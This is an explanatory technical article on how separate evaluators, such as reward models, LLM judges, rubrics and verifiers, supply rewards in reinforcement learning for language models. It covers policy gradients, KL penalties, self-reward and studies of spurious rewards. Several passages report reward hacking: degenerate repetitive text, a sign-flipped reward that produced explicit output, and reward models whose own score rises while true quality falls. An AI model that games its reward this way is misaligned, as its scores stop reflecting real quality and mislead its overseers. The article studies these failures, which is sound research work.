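# Separate evaluators as the reward in reinforcement learning for text generation

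## What are the generator, the evaluator and the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number for each action, and changes so that the numbers rise on average. In text generation, the system is a language model and each action is an answer. Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence: developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage the model writes its own answers and receives only a number for each, instead of text to imitate as in the earlier stages.

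The generator is the language model being trained, which research papers call the policy. The evaluator is whatever scores its answers, and the reward is that score. Developers usually build the evaluator as a separate system, which takes labour and computing power and raises the question of why the generator could not grade itself.

### One training step

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Multiply those probabilities along an answer y to a prompt x, and the product is the probability of the whole answer:

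π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model therefore holds a probability distribution over possible answers to a question rather than a single answer, and software draws from it at random each time someone asks. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbot answers, a user asks who the South African president is. Suppose a model puts probability 0.5 on answers that name Cyril Ramaphosa, 0.3 on answers that name his predecessor Jacob Zuma, and 0.2 on everything else.

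A training step starts with the model generating several answers, say four. Two name Ramaphosa, one names Zuma and one is off topic. The evaluator returns 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.5. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make the two answers above the average slightly more probable and the two below it slightly less. The formula for this adjustment, called the policy gradient, scales each answer's effect by how far its score is from the average. The next step uses new prompts and answers from the updated model.

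Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares each answer's score with the scores in its group. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares the score with a forecast from another network. Both algorithms need only the score from the evaluator. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward need not be differentiable, so the optimiser does not have to trace how the evaluator arrived at it. The evaluator can therefore be a neural network, a compiler or a person.

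The reward is also very coarse. In Clay and colleagues' formal description, every token is an action, and a long conversation can contain more than 10,000 of them. But the reward is typically given once for a whole answer, so it doesn't show which sentences in the answer were good.

### The penalty for moving away

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

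where E is the average over prompts and over the generator's own answers, r is the reward, and π_ref is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the generator's answers, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero while the two models agree and grows as the generator moves away. The number β sets the price of moving, and the whole term is the KL penalty.

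If the reward function stays fixed, the exact solution to this objective is a generator that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.5, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e², about 7.4. In the example above, the probability of naming Ramaphosa would rise from 0.5 to 0.88. A smaller β would move it closer to 1, and a very large β would leave it near 0.5.

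The model can still change a lot under the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful style and adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the original model, or about 1.5 times per token over the 24 tokens of each continuation.

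They used the penalty to discourage the generator from concentrating on a few outputs, to keep the text coherent, and to keep the generator to the kind of text for which the evaluator's scores are meaningful. When they removed the penalty and rewarded only positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but the quality it should measure does not.

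### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People cannot score every answer in a training run. Ziegler and colleagues used about two million answers in theirs but had at most 60,000 human labels. The scores therefore come from a reward model, an evaluator that learns from a limited number of human judgments and can then score any answer to any prompt.

To build an evaluator that outputs a single number, developers take a language model and replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs the score. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, condenses the prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and the new layer only needs to take a weighted sum of them. Training then usually adjusts the whole network along with the new layer.

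The human judgments are mostly comparisons. An early version of the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues asked for marks from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the generator changed. Choosing the better of two answers avoids much of that. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

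Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which is small when the reward model already ranks the pair as the person did. In the PRISM example the annotator preferred an answer naming Ramaphosa to one naming Zuma. Suppose the reward model gives them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Had the annotator chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.70, and the correction to the scores much larger. (Direct preference optimization, a later method, applies a loss of this form to the generator itself.)

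Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. The preferred answer about South Africa was longer than the other and advised the user to check recent sources, so this one label doesn't show whether the annotator cared about the name, the length or the caution.

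In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, such as the score in a game. Text generation has no built-in score. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes the reward model as replacing the part of the environment that returns rewards, except that developers have to learn it from data. Unlike a game's score, a reward model's score can be wrong, because it can fail to match what people want. The model also returns a number for any text, even nonsense. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a public reward model scored the sentence fragments "I love to" at 2.17 and "I love to walk" at −0.39.

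### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots, not to generate text. These tasks took hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could grade. Instead, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a network learned to predict their choices, and the system trained with that network's output as its reward. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious scoring formula.

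Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models. A model trained for style with 5,000 comparisons wrote continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. A model trained to summarize with 60,000 labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied the source, in which case the reward model had learned the same shortcut.

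Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate the human summaries. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after controlling for length, which lowered the human-feedback models' figures by about five points.

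### Judges, rubrics and checking programs

Scalar reward models are no longer the default everywhere. The evaluator can also be a judge, a language model that grades in words or marks. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, with instructions to compare two answers, disregard their order and length, give a brief explanation and then name a winner. Researchers also call judges generative reward models because they generate their verdicts as text.

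Many judges now score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖ·sₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an answer that meets only the first two receives 0.8. The scores can come from a judge, a reward model or a program.

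A verifier, often a short program, decides whether an answer is correct. Clay and colleagues use a competition problem about how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0; the reward is 1 if the final answer is 117 and 0 otherwise. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also lists running code against tests, passing a proof to the proof assistant Lean, and checking a proposed integral numerically at sampled points. Verifiers can also be trained networks. An outcome reward model learns from right-or-wrong labels to estimate whether a solution is correct. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so a long answer gets more feedback than a single number.

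According to Lambert, judges tend to trail scalar reward models on benchmarks for such evaluators. DeepSeek still dropped scalar reward models. In *DeepSeek-V4*'s training, rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check, and a judge with rubrics scores the rest. These facts are compatible because a benchmark tests an evaluator on a fixed set of answers, while the answers keep changing during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reasoned in writing before their verdict were more accurate on fixed data than judges that answered immediately, but the order often reversed when the verdicts served as rewards.

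None of this changes the training step. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards in one formulation, and find that the three differ mainly in what the reward means.

### What "separate" can mean

People may call an evaluator separate because of any of three properties. It may use separate information, such as a human label, a test or a reference answer, that the generator's weights and outputs do not contain. It may perform a separate task, judging answers instead of writing them. Or it may have separate weights, so that updating the generator does not change the evaluator. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

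| Evaluator | Separate information | Separate task | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | Yes, the comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Program that checks against an answer key | Yes, the key | Yes | No learned weights at all |
| Frozen copy of the generator, prompted to grade | No | Yes | Yes, once the generator has changed |
| Judge in *DeepSeek-V4* | Some, a small set of human annotations | Yes | No |
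| Majority vote among the generator's answers | No | No | No |

The DeepSeek case is the most likely to mislead, because a diagram of the system would show no second model even though human annotations enter through the grading. The same network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both together. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a method for training with checklists. The model verifies its own answers, but its training as a verifier relies partly on gold labels. With the frozen copy, the diagram would show a second model, but that model adds no information of its own.

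The word "external" can also be misleading. He et al. divide rewards into intrinsic ones, which come from the generator's confidence or from agreement among its answers, and external ones, in which they include self-verification. In their experiment, one model writes arithmetic expressions to reach a target number and then, under a different prompt, decides whether each expression is right. They call this reward external because checking such an expression is much easier than finding it. Checking is a separate task, but it uses the same weights and no outside label. A reward that a model produces by judging its own answers is a self-reward even if it is classed as external, and its usefulness depends on whether the model judges better than it writes.

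## Why does training a model on its own outputs not simply reinforce them?

In reinforcement learning, the generator trains on text it wrote itself, but on average this alone does not make its common answers more common. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time, that answer makes up 60% of its training examples. Training therefore raises that answer's probability more often than it raises a rarer answer's, but by less each time. When every answer earns the same reward, the updates from all the answers cancel exactly on average, so only differences in reward move the model in a consistent direction.

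### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the probability of answer y and r(y) for its reward. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) · r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Training changes the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The scores are fixed numbers during the step, so only the probabilities change, and ∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y). No computer can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over answers that the generator itself produces:

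∇J = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The policy gradient is the average of the reward times ∇log π(y) over the model's answers y. The term ∇log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes answer y more probable, and the reward scales that change. An optimiser estimates the average from a few sampled answers.

Now suppose that the evaluator gives every answer the same reward c. Then

∇J = c · Σ ∇π(y) = c · ∇(Σ π(y)) = c · ∇1 = 0

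The probabilities of a model's possible outputs always sum to one, so no change in the weights can raise them all. For the same reason, subtracting a fixed number from every reward does not change the average gradient. Rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore have the same effect on average as rewards of 11 and 10, or of 0 and −1.

The number b is called a baseline, and developers use it to reduce noise. With rewards of 11 and 10, every sampled answer gets a large upward push, and it takes many samples for these pushes to cancel and leave the one-point difference. A baseline near the average reward removes most of this noise. In the leave-one-out version that Oertell, Zhan and colleagues describe, the baseline for each answer is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is 1/3 for each successful answer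 and 2/3 for each failed one, so the successes get a push of +2/3 and the failures −2/3. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the pushes +1 and −1. If all four answers score the same, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Plain imitation fits the same formula with a reward of 1 for every text, because fine-tuning on a set of texts raises the log-probability of each one with equal weight. If the texts are fresh, unselected samples from the model itself, the average update is zero.

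### Three answers and three rewards

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It computes a number called a logit for each answer, exponentiates the logits, and divides by their total to get the probabilities. For such a model the gradient with respect to the logit of answer i is

pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward, Σ pⱼ·rⱼ.

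| Reward | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for B, 0 for the others | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| The model's own probability for the answer | +0.084 | −0.048 | −0.036 |

When the evaluator accepts only B, the average reward is 0.3, so B's logit rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.21 and A's falls by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10. When the reward is the model's own probability, the average is 0.46 and only A scores above it, so the same step gives 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. The model draws the same samples in all three cases, so which answer gains depends only on the reward.

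Self-training therefore does entrench a model's habits when the reward rises with the model's own preference, as it does with rewards based on confidence or votes. Repeated training strengthens the preference further.

The zeros in the first row are averages, and individual draws still change the logits. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, drawing A changes the three logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Drawing B changes them by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, and drawing C by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9. Rarer answers are drawn less often, but each draw raises their own logit by more. In ten typical draws, A comes up six times, which raises its logit by 2.4 in total. B and C come up four times between them and lower A's logit by 0.6 each time, which cancels the increase.

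### Where training ends up

The gradient gives the direction of one step. With a fixed reward and a KL penalty, the end point is the exact solution given earlier:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z, the sum of the numerators, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the generator, and the second is largest when the generator equals π*.

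A constant reward multiplies every numerator by the same factor, which normalizing by Z cancels, so the best generator is the reference model itself. Suppose β is 0.5 and the model starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for outputs A, B and C. An evaluator that accepts only B changes these to 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. If each output's reward is instead fixed at its starting probability, they become 0.75, 0.21 and 0.05, which reinforces the output that was already most likely.

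The formula reweights the reference model's own outputs, and Ziegler and colleagues used it that way. For a small model with a known sentiment reward, they drew many continuations from the original model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best achievable reward. After two million training continuations, their trained models still fell significantly short of this estimate, though more training largely closed the gap. Real runs therefore often stop well short of π*.

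### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues also accidentally trained a model on a reversed reward when a change to their code introduced a bug that flipped the reward's sign. The KL penalty is part of the reward in their set-up, so this flip alone would have rewarded the model both for writing what people disliked and for drifting away from ordinary language, which usually produces incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, which apparently cancelled the first flip for that term, and the model stayed close to natural language while optimizing for negative sentiment.

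The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

In the three-answer example, reversing the sign of B's reward gives final probabilities of 0.81, 0.05 and 0.14, compared with 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03 with the correct sign. With the bug, the generator still wrote its own training text, and its output was still fluent, but it was the kind of text that its labellers rated lowest.

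### What sampling error does

The zero-gradient result holds on average over every answer the model could give. A real training step uses a few samples, and their errors do not cancel within the step.

In the simplest example, each new model copies the answer frequencies in a sample from the last one. If the model above writes ten answers, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them is C. The next model then gives C a probability of zero, and so does every later model. Averaged over many such chains of models, the probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but each chain drifts at random until only one answer is left. That answer is A in 60% of chains, B in 30% and C in 10%, because each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its starting probability.

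Answers lose diversity faster with fewer samples per generation. At the start, two answers drawn at random differ with probability 0.54. With n samples per generation, this probability is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average each generation. After ten generations, it averages 0.19 with ten samples per generation and 0.53 with a thousand.

This kind of loss across successive models is called recursive model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied how future language models would be affected once earlier ones had written much of the text online. They found that training indiscriminately on generated content causes irreversible defects. The rare cases in the tails of the distribution disappear, as C does in the example.

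Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) write in *Language Generation with Replay* that the extent and inevitability of collapse are still debated, though they think the evidence shows gradual decline where good data is scarce. They analyze a theoretical worst case. An adversary picks a secret language from a known class and reveals examples of it, but may also include the generator's own earlier outputs, even invalid ones. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid strings that it has not yet seen.

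Replaying the model's outputs does harm only in some versions of this game. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the class, replay does no harm, and the generator needs no extra examples. If the number may depend on the language, a generator can master some classes without replay but not with it. The methods behind the positive results resemble data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, which developers already use. All of these give the training process some way to discount or remove the model's own text. Training on unselected outputs lacks this, unlike training on synthetic data that a verifier has checked.

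Reinforcement learning steps are much smaller than the full copying in the example, and random errors in them don't necessarily reduce variety. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the average effect of one step with random rewards on a model with two possible answers. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly and zero when one answer is certain. On average, entropy fell if the more likely answer had a probability below 0.824 and rose if the probability was higher.

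### Random rewards that seemed to work

If the reward is a coin flip, it carries no information about the answers, and every generator gets the same reward on average. The expected gradient is again zero. In 2025 several groups trained models this way, and some of the models improved.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that initially solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. Rewarding right answers raised that score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards eventually gave similar gains whether the probability of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When the probability was zero, all answers scored the same and the model did not change, as the theory predicts.

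The gains depended on the model and the test. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly scored about the same or worse after training with random rewards. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points with rewards that did not use correct answers.

Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward gives about half the answers a downward push. Most of those answers are correct, just like most of the answers it rewards. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain why a random reward works.

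GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) often make several updates on one batch of answers, so after the first update the model differs from the one that wrote them. To limit the mismatch, both algorithms use clipping. They compare each token's new probability with its old one and stop pushing it up once the ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues showed that clipping makes the expected gradient nonzero even with random rewards, and argued that it favours whatever the model already tends to do.

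In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is writing Python code inside a solution without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Making each answer start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Reinforcing existing habits can therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether those habits are good. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but in the revised abstract of February 2026 they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

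Oertell and colleagues, in an online note from 2025, also blamed the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely, the leave-one-out method described above and one called REBEL. With these methods, the model's performance stayed flat under random rewards and changed only under correct ones. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed performance considerably but in no consistent direction, and one GRPO run improved while another got worse. They then tested GRPO without language, on a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted toward the option that was more probable at the start, and the plain policy gradient did not.

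Chen and colleagues disagreed about clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part is random noise that tends to cancel over many steps, while even a small bias in one direction accumulates. Their experiments are stronger evidence, since accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues saw. Entropy consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of each kind, so lower entropy cannot be the general cause of the gains.

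They also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger models benefit more because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. To support this, they calculated how much of the push toward correct answers is lost under random scoring. With n correct answers in a group of G, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. But this equals the entire push that a perfect evaluator would have given, so the expected push under random scoring is zero for both strong and weak models. The calculation helps to explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not what would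 make them improve.

### Memorised problems and weak starting points

Another explanation is that the benchmark had leaked into the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper from July 2025, repeated the comparison and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the Qwen2.5 models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

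Some of the improvement may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that the base model's initial accuracy is probably an underestimate, because the test's prompt format differed from the one the model knew. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a standard prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. If a better prompt would have produced the same gain, the higher test score is little evidence of what the model learned from the reward.

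Leaked problems cannot be the full explanation, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive saved versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. The version from the end of general pretraining solved 2.5% of them before training with rewards. Correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After a little further pretraining on selected, higher-quality data, the model solved 13.5% before training with rewards, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

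The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. The effect also did not last. Across twelve versions from this later stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether strong models gain because they write better answers. They trained the earlier and later versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, using two sets of answers and 16 paired runs for each set. The later version gained 4.5 points on one set and 13.7 on the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since the training text was the same, the difference must lie in the models themselves. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a math problem, the best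 of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

These results are compatible with the zero-gradient argument, which concerns the average direction in which the weights move. Accuracy is not a linear function of the weights, so movements that average to zero can still change average accuracy, especially for a model whose accuracy starts too low to fall much. Random rewards can therefore lead a model to use an ability it already has, but they don't push the weights in a consistent direction, which is why the runs differ so much. In one of the sets above, the best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying that run requires correct answers, so the answer key then acts as an evaluator.

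The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a higher score after training does not show that a new evaluator supplied useful information. A comparison with random rewards, over several runs and more than one family of models, is a much better test.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

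An evaluator's scores can also contain the right information and still train the model very slowly. In the three-answer example, suppose the evaluator gives B a score of 0.51 and the others 0.50. It still ranks B first, but the gradients shrink from −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03 to −0.0018, +0.0021 and −0.0003.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score:

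Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r(y)])²]

The averages are over the generator's own answers to a prompt. The variance is 0.21 when B scores 1 and the others 0, and 0.000021 when B scores 0.51 and the others 0.50. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the evaluator is, because accuracy depends only on whether the evaluator ranks pairs of answers correctly.

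To test this against a known standard of quality, they treated one strong reward model's scores as the truth. They trained five other reward models to imitate its preferences, and made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly and had a variance of 0.111. The generator improved significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, including one that ranked only 66% of pairs of the generator's answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Across all the rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the generator's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The second correlation is negative partly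 because the rewards included the squeezed one, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but produce slow improvement.

For the first couple of passes, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. But with longer training, the true quality of the answers levelled off sooner with the imperfect model and could decline through reward hacking. High variance also does not make up for poor accuracy. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality.

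Scaling up the scores enlarges small differences between them, but it enlarges any errors just as much. The same is true when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If the evaluator gives all the answers in a group exactly the same score, neither method can separate them.

Reward variance also depends on the generator. A reward model may give widely different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, for example because the second model almost never writes the kind of answer the reward model scores highly. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with the same four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next.

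## What can an evaluator supply that the generator cannot?

An evaluator can give the generator information it lacks, such as the result of a test. It can also pick out good answers that the generator writes only occasionally, which needs no new information if judging an answer is easier than producing one. New information can take a model beyond what it learned in earlier training, but a model that selects among its own answers is limited by how well it can judge them.

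### The information objection

A model that has never seen the result of an election can write a thousand answers about who won without producing any evidence about the winner. If it starts by giving two candidates equal probability, training on its own answers does not change those probabilities on average. Checking the official count would show who won.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) states the general argument in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Write P_t for the model's weights after t rounds of training, Q_t for the data it generates in the next round, and X for the ability it is supposed to acquire. If generation and training use no signal about X beyond P_t, then

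I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t, Q_t; X) = I(P_t; X)

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. Processing data can't add information about something outside the data. The randomness in sampling doesn't add any either, because it is independent of X.

The assumption behind this proof does not hold for many evaluators. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists three signals that open the loop: fresh human data, feedback from an environment, and a fixed verifier that is independent of the model's current state. The human comparisons, answer keys and program tests described earlier qualify, and so does a document that only the judge sees, such as a reference summary.

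A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, so training needs many verdicts. The amount falls as the outcome becomes more predictable, to 0.88 bits if the generator is right 30% of the time and 0.08 bits if it is right 1% of the time.

The other answer to the objection is that mutual information ignores how much computation a task takes. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in the mathematical sense the factors add no information. Finding them takes a long series of trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model that multiplies well can recognise the right factors even if it rarely writes them on the first attempt.

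*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the same distinction between extra computation, which can improve access to the information in the original observations, and new observations, which change the information itself. The boundary is less clear in practice. For example, a program that multiplies the two factors returns a result the model could have worked out, but does so without error.

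### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement from reweighting a model's answers by an evaluator's scores. Let u(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and J(f) the average true quality of generator f's answers. An evaluator g scores each answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight. The weight can be 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, or exp(score/β), as in the solution to the KL-penalised objective. The reweighted generator is

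f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(score of y)

and the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

When the generator grades its own answers, f and g are the same model. Writing out the two averages for a single prompt gives gap = Cov(w, u)/E[w], the covariance between weight and quality divided by the average weight. The gap is zero if the answers are equally good or if the weights have no linear relation to quality. It is negative if the evaluator tends to favour worse answers.

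Song and colleagues therefore require varied answers and informative scores. They also require that training reproduce the reweighted distribution. The improvement from one round is at least the gap minus whatever is lost in the update.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are right, and an evaluator accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 240 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so 63% of the accepted answers are right, 33 percentage points more than in the full set. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were right, it would keep 40 right answers and 190 wrong ones, and 17% of the accepted answers would be right.

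In both cases, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 4. Halving the false-positive rate to 10% doubles this factor to 8 and raises accuracy in the 300-answer case to 77%. Accepting every right answer while still accepting 20% of the wrong ones raises the factor only to 5 and accuracy to 68%. When there are plenty of samples, rejecting more wrong answers is more useful than accepting the remaining right ones.

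Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement. In the 300-answer case it is 33/70, or 47%. Without this correction, a model that is already right 99% of the time would seem bad at improving itself, because it can gain at most one percentage point.

### Where models have a gap

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024, before any instruction training, and had models grade the answers. Grading methods included the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", a score given after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between answers.

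On the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the smallest Qwen models and Llama-2 7B had gaps at or below zero with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models consistently had positive gaps when they reasoned in writing before grading. With such grading, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, grading by the probability of "Correct" gained 5.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and only 2.4 for the 72-billion-parameter model, which had less room to improve.

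Two other tasks, trivia questions from Natural Questions and four-by-four sudoku, gave very different results. The table shows results for Qwen-2, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.79 | 2.1 | −0.07 |
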